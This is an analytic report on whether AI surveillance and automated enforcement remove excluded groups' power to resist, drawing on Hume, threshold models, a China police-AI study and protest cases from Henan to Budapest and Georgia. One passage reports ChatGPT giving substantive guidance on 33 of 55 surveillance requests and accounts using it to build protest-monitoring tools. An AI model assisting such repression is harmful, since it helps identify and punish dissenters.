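# Whether AI surveillance and automated enforcement make resistance by excluded groups impossible

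## The claim, and why the power to resist matters

AI surveillance uses machine-learning software to watch people through cameras, phones and online messages, and to identify those an authority wants to stop. Automated enforcement uses machines to act against them. Software may bar a person from a train, a drone may follow a march, and in the extreme case a weapon may fire without a soldier operating it. Some writers argue that these technologies together, once they are good enough, would leave certain people unable to fight back.

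An excluded group consists of people, or other parties with interests of their own, who are denied a share in power, resources or decisions about the future. The excluder is the government, coalition or institution that denies them that share. Resistance is any act by which the group harms or hinders the excluder in response. The worry is that a group that can no longer do either has nothing to bargain with, so whoever holds power can shut it out permanently without suffering any consequences.

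That worry combines two questions that may well have different answers: whether resistance becomes impossible, and whether excluding people then has no bad consequences for those who do it.

### The steps the claim depends on

For AI to take away the power to resist, five things have to go right for the excluder:

1. It detects resistance, ideally while people are still planning it.
2. It identifies who is behind the plan.
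3. It applies force, which can mean gunfire but more often means an arrest, a travel ban or a visit from the police.
4. The people or machines it sends obey.
5. The whole apparatus of sensors, networks, data and power supply keeps working, for years and under attack.

During the covid pandemic, a Chinese phone app called the Health Code gave each person a colour that decided whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, depositors caught up in a banking scandal in Henan province planned to travel to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts that local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red remotely, which kept them from going. This is preventive repression, meaning arrest, disruption or intimidation before any resistance takes place. The officials needed no violence, and they succeeded because they already knew whom to stop.

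The chance that the whole chain holds is roughly the product of the chances that each link holds. If each of the five links held 95 times in 100 and they failed independently, the chain would hold about 77 times in 100. Real links are not independent (one power cut can disable both the cameras and the drones), and an excluder can also make up for a weak link with a strong one. Iran's government had AI-driven street cameras before the uprising of January 2026, and millions of people came out anyway. On Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed thirty thousand. A ruler who is willing to shoot into crowds doesn't need to know who organised them. The claim about AI is mostly that the full chain offers a way to suppress resistance early and with little effort.

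### Who advances the claim and who doubts it

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, states the claim most plainly. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. According to the profile, surveillance technology "could make it impossible to organise resistance", advanced lie detection may expose dissidents, and autonomous weapons may put whole armies in one person's hands. Military leaders have sometimes refused orders that they thought tyrannical, and weapons that need no crew take away that chance to refuse.

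In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) suppose that AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic power, staffed by loyal AI systems, could then keep any opponent from overthrowing it. They call this a dominant institution, and claim that it is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

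80,000 Hours very roughly estimates a 25% chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible within about a century, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, which multiply to 0.3%. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the profile cites, gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. Both figures are for something much larger than the exclusion of a group. A government would not have to rule the world or last a thousand years to hold down one province. 80,000 Hours also puts the chance of success low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so its estimate already assumes that some resistance, at least from outside, still works. The organisation has since become more worried about the wider problem. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile Hadshar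 published in April 2025 and updated that December, it counts AI-enabled concentration of power "among the most pressing issues in the world".

The doubters mostly accept that surveillance works up to a point. Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already on file, but they deny that it can pick unknown dissidents out of millions of ordinary citizens without either flagging innocent people or missing real opponents. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, dispute the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than it helps the societies that might resist them. In Truex's *Will AI create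 permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts takes a middle position. She allows that a government that reads its surveillance data by machine may depend less on human watchers with their own incentives, but she thinks that is far from the full story.

The two camps are partly discussing different situations. The sceptics draw their evidence from today's cameras, filters and police forces, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a workforce of machines that does not exist yet, so both could be right. But they do conflict on one point, because Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI will only move the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, never remove it.

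### Hume on creatures who cannot resist

The classic explanation of why the power to hurt an excluder matters so much is in David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means rules about property and promises, exists because it is useful. He tests this by imagining circumstances in which the rules would lose their point, such as unlimited abundance, where nobody would need property, or a shipwreck or famine, where nobody would respect it. He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment".

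Hume writes that we would be "bound by the laws of humanity to give gentle usage to these creatures", but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no rights or property against us. He reasons that the strong gain from accepting the restraint of a rule of justice only if breaking it brings them some inconvenience. Mistreating these creatures brings none, so the rule would be useless and would never arise. Their only protection would be our "compassion and kindness", which Hume calls "the only check, by which they curb our lawless will."

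Hume's creatures have both reason and a grievance. Baier (1980) points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they can obey, give up possessions and resent their position. The equality that Hume requires for justice is the ability to make resentment felt, and somebody else's technology could take that ability away from people who had not otherwise changed.

Zagorac (2015) argues in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that the remaining goodwill is not enough to protect the vulnerable. Hume's "humanity" is a real concern for others that can extend to any creature that feels, but in practice people act on it mostly towards those close to them. Acting on it towards strangers makes a person admirable, but failing to do so does not make a person vicious. An excluded group is usually distant from the excluder, almost by definition, so it would be relying on goodwill where it is weakest.

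Baier objects that Hume seems to assume the rules will not cover the weak because the weak have no part in making them. Children make no laws, yet they can hold rights and benefit from laws that adults agree on. The powerful can choose to bind themselves, so a group without power can still have rights. Baier suggests reading Hume more charitably, as saying that the conventions of the strong might not protect the weak, and that the weak cannot depend on them to do so. This seems right, and it weakens the conclusion without removing the danger. Children also have parents who love them, and they grow up. A group with no advocates among the powerful, and no prospect of joining them, is worse off than the example suggests.

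Hume's own examples are also mixed. He says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. But he also says that men, if they united, would be strong enough to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women are commonly able to break up this alliance by winning over individual men, and so gain a share in the rights of society. So a group that would lose any fight may still have leverage if some members of the stronger group will not help keep it down.

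### Rebellion, sabotage, exit, and defection by insiders

Resistance takes three forms here, and surveillance does not bear on them equally.

Rebellion is an open, collective challenge to the excluder's control. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and their revolt led to Haiti's independence. A rebellion needs many people who communicate with each other, which gives a surveillance system plenty to detect.

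Sabotage is damage to something the excluder relies on. French railway workers under German occupation derailed trains and wrecked locomotives. Sabotage depends mainly on what the saboteur can reach. A handful of people can do it, sometimes one person, so there may be no organisation to infiltrate.

Exit means leaving the excluder's reach or withdrawing labour and cooperation. So many East Germans left for the West that their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. In 1980 shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike, and the Polish government agreed to allow them an independent trade union. Exit needs no violence and sometimes no secrecy, but it hurts only an excluder that wants the group's labour, taxes or presence. Machines that do the group's work would weaken a strike even if nobody watched the strikers.

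Insider defection, in which someone the excluder relies on refuses to cooperate, leaks information, commits sabotage or changes sides, is a separate matter because that person is not a member of the excluded group. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Their refusal mattered, as did the crowd outside. An excluded group can encourage defections but cannot order them, so it makes little sense to count defection as the group's own power, but an assessment of the excluder's risks that omits it has a serious gap.

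### When exclusion pays

A simple comparison makes the strategic side of Hume's point easier to handle. The excluder can reach a settlement with the group, or it can keep the group out. A settlement has a price of inclusion, which is what the excluder would have to give the group for it to accept. Keeping the group out has three costs. Exclusion pays when

$$E + pD + G < \text{price of inclusion}$$

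where *E* is the cost of enforcement, *p* the probability of damaging resistance, *D* the damage if it happens, and *G* the gains from cooperation that the excluder forgoes, such as the group's work and trade. All the amounts are in the same units and over the same period. Insider defection enters through *p*, since a force that may desert makes successful resistance more likely, and through *E*, since loyalty costs money.

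The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them. They set the price of inclusion at 10.

| Case | *E* | *p* | *D* | *E* + *pD* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 0.1 | 60 | 12 | Inclusion |
| With AI | 1 | 0.01 | 60 | 1.6 | Exclusion, unless *G* exceeds 8.4 |
| With AI, much greater possible damage | 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 11 | Inclusion |

Without AI, an excluder loses 12 plus *G* by shutting the group out, where *G* is the loss from forgone cooperation, so even a selfish excluder does better to settle. With AI, enforcement takes few resources and resistance rarely succeeds. The loss drops to 1.6 plus *G*, and the same excluder shuts the group out unless *G* is more than 8.4. This report later considers whether *G* would be that large once machines do most work.

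AI could remove an excluded group's leverage just by lowering the cost of enforcement. Suppose that AI cut this cost to 1 but left resistance as likely to succeed as before, at 0.1. Exclusion would then cost 7 plus *G*, and it would still be worthwhile whenever *G* was below 3. With *E* at 1, *D* at 60 and *G* at zero, exclusion is worthwhile for any *p* below 0.15, so the group could lose its leverage even if resistance became somewhat more likely to succeed than it was before AI. Considering only whether dissidents can evade surveillance misses this effect.

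In the bottom row, by contrast, a successful act would do 1,000 in damage, so a probability of one in a hundred means an expected loss of 10, which alone equals the whole cost of inclusion. With *E* at 1 and *G* at zero, the excluder would have to push *p* below 0.009 to come out ahead. An attack on a power grid, a biological weapon or an attack on the control system itself might do damage on that scale. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty here, because a hack might do more harm where power is centralised than where it is spread out.

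The comparison simplifies by assuming that the excluder is a single calculating actor who is indifferent to risk and to right and wrong, and who knows *p*. Real rulers have to guess *p*, and one who overrates his surveillance may exclude a group that can still hurt him.

Holding the price of inclusion fixed at 10 is also a problem, because a group with no other options will accept less. If AI made resistance so hopeless that the group would settle for 1, settling would again cost the excluder less than exclusion, at 1.6, and the excluder might well offer to settle. The group would then be formally included, but on miserable terms, because it had lost its leverage. That is arguably closer to Hume's picture than outright expulsion, since his powerless creatures live among their masters and keep what their masters permit.

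### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who say that AI will make resistance impossible could mean that no individual act will succeed, so every saboteur will fail and every fugitive will be caught. They could mean that no collective action will form, because the authorities will break up each group before it can act. Or they could mean that no amount of resistance will change what the excluder chooses to do.

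The first meaning is very demanding, and the claim's serious defenders do not need it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect even a dominant institution to make occasional mistakes. 80,000 Hours uses the second meaning when it writes about organising. But the third is enough to support the strategic conclusion that an excluder can shut a group out because the group cannot make it regret doing so. In the terms of the comparison, *E* + *pD* + *G* has to stay below the price of inclusion, but neither *p* nor *E* has to be zero.

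Two recent cases show how much these meanings differ. In the White Paper protests of November 2022, people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's covid lockdowns. Collective action formed despite China's extensive surveillance. The authorities later detained or pressured some of those who took part, so the protests went badly for them. Yet on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping easing of the restrictions since the pandemic began. The protests were not the only cause, since Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to mounting economic and administrative strain, but they plausibly helped to change the government's choice.

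In Iran in January 2026, by contrast, collective action formed on an enormous scale, in all 31 provinces, and the regime did not give way. Resistance had failed in the third sense, and AI played little part. The government achieved that outcome through mass killing, which in the comparison is a very high *E*. If AI could produce the same result at a small fraction of that *E*, many governments that now settle with their opponents would have less reason to.

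## How monitoring stops people from organising

The officials in Henan could keep the depositors at home because they already knew who the depositors were. A government that fears a protest usually doesn't have a list of likely protesters. Monitoring is meant to produce one early enough for the police to act before a crowd forms.

### From a face in the street to a name on a list

Monitoring starts with collecting data, and governments already hold a lot of it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used in six countries, including the United States, the Netherlands, China and Russia. It finds that authorities in both democracies and autocracies combined administrative records and used them for law enforcement or political punishment. Cameras, phones and messages add to these records.

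In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was carrying out a large operation in Minneapolis. Residents were protesting against it and following its agents. Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations* describes how agents identified some of these residents. The agents scanned faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify and used Clearview AI, a company whose database held more than 50 billion images in June 2024, many of them copied from the open internet. Once they had a name, they could use a Palantir database that combines government records with commercial data to help locate people. Other tools gather social media posts and, in some cases, the location or contents of a phone. Agents can become confident in a doubtful face match if a post or location record points to the same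 person.

The government can use footage filmed by other people to identify protesters. In at least one Minneapolis case, FBI agents ran facial recognition on stills from protest videos that members of the public had posted online. The resulting identification later appeared in a criminal complaint about alleged property damage.

Authorities cannot follow everyone, so they rank people by suspicion. Hussain (2026) describes two examples in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme, analysed the communications records of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour the authorities consider a sign of instability. The police sometimes intervene based on an uncertain score.

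Someone then has to act on the list, and the action can be very small. On 10 January Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer with a group that observes ICE, was driving behind an agent in the Minneapolis area. He stopped, walked up to her car and addressed her by name, although they had never met, and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she received an email revoking her fast-track privileges at airports, without explanation. She has joined a lawsuit to find out why. If the two events are connected, the government needed only a face scan and an email to penalise her for observing.

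### Language models as cheap readers

Messages used to be harder to exploit than faces because somebody had to read them. Suppose the people of a city send ten million messages a day and an analyst can read a thousand. Reading everything would take 10,000 analysts. If software could discard all but one message in a thousand, ten analysts could read the remaining messages.

Older filters could do some of this by searching for keywords, but they miss a protest that people call a picnic. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can sort text by meaning. Hussain cites earlier research in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, needed only a few examples to sort text accurately enough for many practical tasks. Language models also translate and summarise, so the analyst need not know the language of the people under surveillance. Sania and colleagues likewise describe a dramatic fall in the cost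 and labour of maintaining large-scale surveillance. This lowers *E*, the cost of enforcement in the comparison between exclusion and settlement.

People have already tried to use commercial chatbots to help monitor protests. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to search social media for human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. They also had the chatbot translate protest announcements and analyse screenshots of posts about protests for Uyghur rights. OpenAI's report is good evidence of what the users intended, but much weaker evidence of whether the tool worked.

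Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested the public version of ChatGPT with 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, and it gave substantive guidance in response to 33. The requests were not a representative sample, and building a working system takes much more than written guidance. But refusals by ChatGPT would do little to hinder a government that runs its own model.

### Why stopping a few people can stop a crowd

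A police force that can detain fifty people in a night can't detain everyone who might join a protest of a hundred thousand. Monitoring can therefore prevent a mass protest only if stopping a few people affects what the rest do.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter supplied the standard explanation of how monitoring can stop people from organising. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before joining themselves. People who expect to gain a lot from rioting, and to lose little if the police arrest them, have low thresholds. Those with a threshold of zero, whom he calls instigators, will riot alone.

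In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts a riot by throwing a stone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before, the first person still throws the stone, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. That single arrest reduces the riot from 100 people to one without changing how angry the other 98 are.

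Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general condition. For everyone in a group of *N* people to join, it must be true at every level of participation *L* from 0 to *N* − 1 that

$$\text{number of people with threshold} \le L \;>\; L$$

The crowd stops growing where this fails. Without the person whose threshold is 1, it fails at *L* = 1, with only one person rioting. If the police had instead detained the person with threshold 60, the riot would have reached 60 people before it stalled. So the police gain most by finding the people who would join early. That is harder than finding known agitators, because the person with threshold 1 is only the first to follow and may never have led or written anything.

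Monitoring can also stop people from organising without any arrests. Thresholds depend partly on how likely arrest is and how much harm it would do. If new cameras raised everyone's threshold by one, the thresholds in the example would run from 1 to 100, so nobody would be willing to go first and no crowd would form. A large crowd normally protects its members because the police can't identify them all. Facial recognition weakens that protection, so a person who would once have joined a crowd of fifty may wait for five hundred, or stay at home.

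But the result with one missing person depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko changed the model so that people occasionally join too early or hold back when they would normally join, with an average error rate of about 3%. In groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25, the riot spread to nearly everyone in only a quarter of the groups when there were no errors. With errors, it spread to everyone within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable. In a large population, somebody is likely to join by chance in place of the missing person.

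This simulation has no police. Real police could detain the newcomer too, and then the next one. But removing a fixed set of ringleaders once is not enough, so the excluder has to keep finding people who gave no sign of being dangerous until they acted.

### Hidden discontent

Thresholds are also hard to observe because people conceal them. In work published between 1989 and 1995, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" to describe how people publicly support a government they privately want gone because they fear the consequences of honesty. Each person weighs the likely punishment for speaking out against the discomfort of hiding their views. As more people speak out, the risk to each of them falls, until speaking out becomes the better choice. That point differs from person to person and works like one of Granovetter's thresholds.

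If Kuran is right, monitoring deters people by making it riskier to say what they think. It also isolates them, because each discontented person sees neighbours who appear content and concludes that few others would join any resistance.

But people also look content to the ruler. Suppose that in the group of 100, nobody has threshold 1 and two people have threshold 2. The ruler sees one dissident and 99 people who seem loyal. If one of the two people with threshold 2 becomes slightly less patient and his threshold drops to 1, all 100 protest, and the ruler has had no warning. Macy and Evtushenko mention the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union as surprises that scholars have explained in this way.

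AI that reads private messages could detect this pretence only if people still write honestly in them. Messages that people believe are private may reveal much of what they think, but secret monitoring doesn't deter anyone. Once people know that a machine reads their chats, they have a reason to lie there too. To some extent, an excluder therefore has to choose between deterring people and learning what they think.

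### Police AI and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best available test of whether monitoring reduces unrest. It uses 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. The episodes include protests as well as public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. The paper also uses 28,023 contracts, selected from nearly three million government procurement contracts, in which police forces and other public security bodies bought from facial-recognition firms.

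"AI-tocracy" first shows that police in China buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest. A prefecture (an administrative area below a province) with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology reduces unrest, because the places with the most AI could also have the most unrest even if every system worked.

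Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people go out and protest but which the police can't control. They gave an algorithm 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and air pressure, and had it select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This let them test whether unrest-prone weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI.

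Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather favourable to unrest was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation higher, the figure was about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, whereas cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. Software's ability to identify people seems to matter more than the filming itself.

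The result could arise because places that buy AI are better governed or have already cracked down in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no such effect. The effect of unrest-prone weather also did not differ in places with more unrest in the past. These checks help, but only the weather is random in this design, since police departments chose how much AI to buy. The estimate is also not very precise. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

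The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That suggests a lower *E* as well as a lower probability of unrest. Within two years of winning a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. Police spending on repression therefore helps to fund better tools, some of which may make repression cheaper.

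I think we can learn little from this about a serious revolt, because the design isolates a particular kind of unrest.

 

People who stay at home because of rain are probably the easiest to deter, so the result from Beraja and colleagues is weak evidence about people who would march in any weather. The study also left out the small number of national-level events, and its data end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests spread across several cities. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data also cannot show whether the police arrested the would-be protesters or only frightened them.

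### When the opposition has the technology too

Technology also gives protesters better tools. They can organise a march with the same phones that reveal their locations. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model in which technology helps both sides.

In the model, a government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, while an opposition group chooses how much effort *m* to put into mobilising. *S*(*r*) is the probability that the government stops the group before it has organised. *W*(*m*) is the probability that the group, if it does organise, brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

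$$[1 - S(r)] \times W(m)$$

The government and the group can each improve their chances by putting in more effort. Effort is burdensome, but better technology makes additional effort easier for both. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, so it acts on what it expects the other to do. If the government expects more mobilising, it represses more because it has more to prevent. The group mobilises less when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted.

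Dragu and Lupu prove that better technology always increases preventive repression in this model. Technology can make repression easier, and if easier communication encourages the opposition to mobilise, the government has a further reason to repress. As a result, fewer opposition groups manage to organise. This holds even for a technology that helps only the opposition, as a new messaging app might. The government is worse off with the app and would rather ban it. But if the app spreads anyway, the government represses so much harder that the group is less likely to organise than before.

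The government may still be no safer, because *W* can rise as well. If, for illustration, *S* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and *W* from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability that the government falls increases from 10% to 12%. Fewer movements would start, but those that did would be more likely to succeed. The model therefore supports the view that AI makes organising harder, but it does not imply that AI makes rulers secure.

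The model also leaves out that repression can make people angrier. The opposition in the model wants to win as much after a wave of arrests as before. If arrests bring new people into the opposition, more repression could produce more mobilising, and the result might not hold. The model also gives only the direction of each effect, not its size, so *S* might rise from 0.5 to 0.51 or to 0.99.

*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Dragu and Lupu, 2022) uses Egypt as an example. Activists used social media to organise the protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and his government was not very good at digital surveillance. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government has built far more of it, and no comparable movement has appeared. Dragu and Lupu say only that preventive repression may be part of the reason. The example can't support much more than that, because Sisi's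 government has also jailed many opponents. They also observed in March 2022, about eight months before the White Paper protests, that most protests in China were small, local and short-lived.

### Watching protesters in Delhi and Minneapolis

In June and July 2026 tens of thousands of students gathered at Jantar Mantar, a traditional protest site in Delhi, after a leak forced the authorities to void the results of the national medical entrance exam. They wanted the education minister to resign. Many supported the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement named after a judge's remark comparing jobless young people to cockroaches.

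Inzamam and Kar (2026), who covered the protests as reporters, describe the police surveillance there in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*. AI-enabled cameras lined the surrounding streets, a surveillance tower recorded around the clock, and drones circled overhead. Photographers working for the police moved through the crowd, and at least one officer wore smart glasses. A van called Ikshana, parked near the entrance, has eight cameras and compares faces with police databases in real time.

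Delhi's police first acquired facial recognition in 2018 to trace missing children. According to The New Indian Express, they were using it on a political crowd within a year. The police say that live monitoring helps them prevent violence and find known offenders, and that they delete data on faces that match nobody. A petition before the Delhi High Court challenges the practice. Activists allege that protesters were warned that the footage could reach their parents, universities or employers. Such a warning could raise a student's threshold for joining a protest, even without an arrest.

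William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had sat the exam, told Inzamam and Kar that he "always felt watched". He said he had seen police at a metro station detain students they recognised from footage by their bags or the style of their masks. He kept going to the protests anyway. Monitoring on this scale did not prevent a mass protest from forming. The demonstrations lasted for weeks, and the police resorted to tear gas, pellet guns and bamboo sticks to disperse the crowds.

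The monitoring may still have kept many people away. Reporters at a protest meet the people who came, and neither Inzamam and Kar nor The New Indian Express estimates how many students stayed at home out of fear. In Minneapolis, local activists say that ICE agents told at least seven US citizens that they were recording them with facial recognition, and one agent told a protester that she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued, arguing that the combined tools give the government unprecedented power to monitor and deter dissent. But Biometric Update also reports no measure of whether fewer people protested or observed ICE as a result.

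To measure that, a study like the Chinese weather one would have to compare similar protests where the amount of monitoring varied for reasons unrelated to likely turnout.

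## How people evade monitoring or defy it openly

William Tharien kept protesting at Jantar Mantar in full view of the cameras. Other people hide their identity, which can spare them a penalty, or plan through channels that nobody watches. Some resist through acts too small to prove, such as working slowly, which do a little harm at little risk. Open defiance like Tharien's is safest in a crowd too large for the police to punish everyone, even if they could identify them all.

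### Hiding from cameras and phones

A protester's disguise has to work against every sensor for the whole protest, because the police need only one good match. In November 2022 a man in his twenties named Zhang wore a balaclava and goggles to one of the White Paper protests in Beijing. When he thought plainclothes officers were following him, he ducked into some bushes and changed his jacket, and he got home safely. The next day the police called to say that his phone had been near the protest, and twenty minutes later three officers knocked on his door, although he had never told them where he lived. Deccan Herald, which published his account, reports that he had underestimated the police's phone trackers, small boxes with antennas that imitate a mobile phone mast so that passing phones connect to them. Another man took off his medical mask at one point during the protest, and two days later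 the police told him that facial recognition had identified him.

Private channels have a similar weakness. After the police contacted them, many protesters avoided Telegram, Signal and VPNs (which can carry internet traffic past the censors) because they feared these tools would draw more attention. Encryption hides what people write but often not that they are using it, so it protects them best where millions use the same app for ordinary reasons. Talking in person leaves less of a trace, but it spreads information slowly, and the Chinese police also used informants.

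The police usually made the people they traced promise not to protest again, and kept detention for organisers and the most outspoken. In a report carried by Channels TV, a lawyer who took more than 20 calls about the arrests said most of the detentions she heard of lasted under 24 hours. Some people fared worse. Global Voices describes a secret nationwide crackdown that began in early December, as Beijing was dropping its covid restrictions. It drew wide attention only in mid-January, when a video appeared that the editor Cao Zhixin had recorded before being arrested. Human Rights Watch (2023) called on the authorities to stop harassing the protesters' lawyers and friends as well.

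The end of the restrictions did not protect the people who had protested against them. Zhang said the visit had left him "terrified", and he expected it to be very hard to mobilise people again.

### Identifying people faster than courts can punish them

Suppose the police identify 100,000 people at a banned march and want to take all of them to court. If the courts can process 500 cases a week, they will need 200 weeks, or nearly four years, to finish, even if better cameras identify people faster.

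A larger crowd also lowers each person's risk. These courts can process 26,000 cases a year, so a randomly chosen member of a crowd of 35,000 has a 74% chance of facing a case within the year. The chance falls to 26% in a crowd of 100,000 and 13% in a crowd of 200,000. Someone with a high threshold for joining may therefore come to a huge march after staying away from a small one.

But instead of choosing at random, the police can start with the organisers and might get through all of them in the first week. They could also announce that they will prosecute people in the order they arrive at the march. Nobody would then want to be among the first 500, and if everybody waits for others to go first, the march may never start. Courts with very little capacity could deter an enormous crowd this way, provided the cameras recorded when each person arrived and people believed the threat.

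Automatic penalties could remove the limit set by court capacity. Software can match a face to an identity record and issue a fine, and a bank can then hand over the money or block the account, all without a judge. The government could send 100,000 fines overnight. At €500 each they would bring in €50 million, so *E*, the cost of enforcement, might become negative. The courts would limit enforcement again only if people could appeal before losing the money. They would then have 20 weeks of work if one person in ten appealed, and the queue would again be 200 weeks long if everyone did.

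### Budapest Pride, June 2025

On 18 March 2025, within 24 hours and without public consultation, Hungary's parliament passed amendments that effectively banned Pride marches and made attending one a petty offence. The amendments also allowed facial recognition for every petty offence, even jaywalking. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, a legal analysis by four civil liberties advocates (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues), explains how the system works. The police submit a still image of a face, and the software converts it into a numerical template. It compares this template with those made from official photographs, including identity card, passport and driving licence photos, and returns the five closest matches. An officer then decides which of the five, if any, is the suspect.

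Fines for attending ran from 6,500 to 200,000 forints (about €500). In their *Q&A* (2025), the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two other rights groups warned that the state could take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts or salaries. People had to pay within 30 days of learning of the fine, whereas for other petty offences the 30 days began only once the decision was final. bne IntelliNews reported that critics feared the government could now punish protesters remotely, with less need for visible crackdowns.

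Some of the work still had to be done case by case. The police could fine only people they had warned on the spot, for instance by loudspeaker, and had to prove that each person had heard the warning and stayed. Liability lapsed after two years. At the assumed 500 cases a week, the courts would have dealt with 52,000 people in that time. The rights groups promised to publish model appeals that anyone could adapt, and told readers that the risk to everyone would fall as more people attended.

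About 100,000 people marched in Budapest Pride on 28 June despite Hungary's ban (OPB, *Around 100,000 march in Budapest Pride event in defiance of Hungary's ban*, 2025). The organisers claimed more than 200,000, and later 300,000. The previous record was 35,000. The authorities had installed extra cameras in the city centre, and technicians were taking down the temporary ones within an hour of the end. It is unclear what the police did with the footage. When the Hungarian news site Telex asked whether they had used facial recognition, the police answered that they would act in accordance with the law (Telex, *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever*, 2025). Silk's *Budapest police say won't prosecute Pride participants* (2025) reports that the authorities did use it, but gives no details.

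On 7 July the police announced that they would not act against anyone for attending. They said people had believed the march was legal because Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared it a municipal event, which the assembly rules did not cover. They did not mention the size of the crowd. Their decision therefore doesn't prove that the marchers escaped punishment because there were too many of them to punish, although a police force facing 100,000 separate cases had good reason to welcome a legal excuse.

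The organisers had a harder time. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026 and sought to fine him, and in February they charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised a Pride march in the city of Pécs, with offences that carry up to a year in prison. On 4 June they announced they had dropped both cases, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). By then voters had removed the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, and the European Union's highest court had ruled that the "child protection" law behind the ban violated EU law. The Straits Times' *Hungarian prosecutors drop charges against Budapest mayor for organising Pride march* calls the Budapest march one of the biggest shows of opposition to Orbán, but nobody can say how much it contributed to his defeat ten months later. Many excluded groups have no sympathetic mayor to take the blame, and no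 outside court or free election that can overrule the government.

### Fines and frozen accounts in Georgia

Georgia's government fined people who protested after it suspended talks on joining the European Union in November 2024. The protests were daily, and crowds kept returning even though police used water cannon and rubber bullets and detained at least 486 people in November and December. *Seen and silenced* (2026), Global Voices' edited version of an investigation first published by AlgorithmWatch, reports that the interior ministry had a Russian-made system called Polyface, which matches faces in a crowd to photographs in the civil registry. In mid-March 2025 a court summoned a woman named Nino over a road blockade two and a half months earlier and showed her footage of herself. Her fine was 5,000 lari (about €1,620), and five months later she found her bank accounts frozen.

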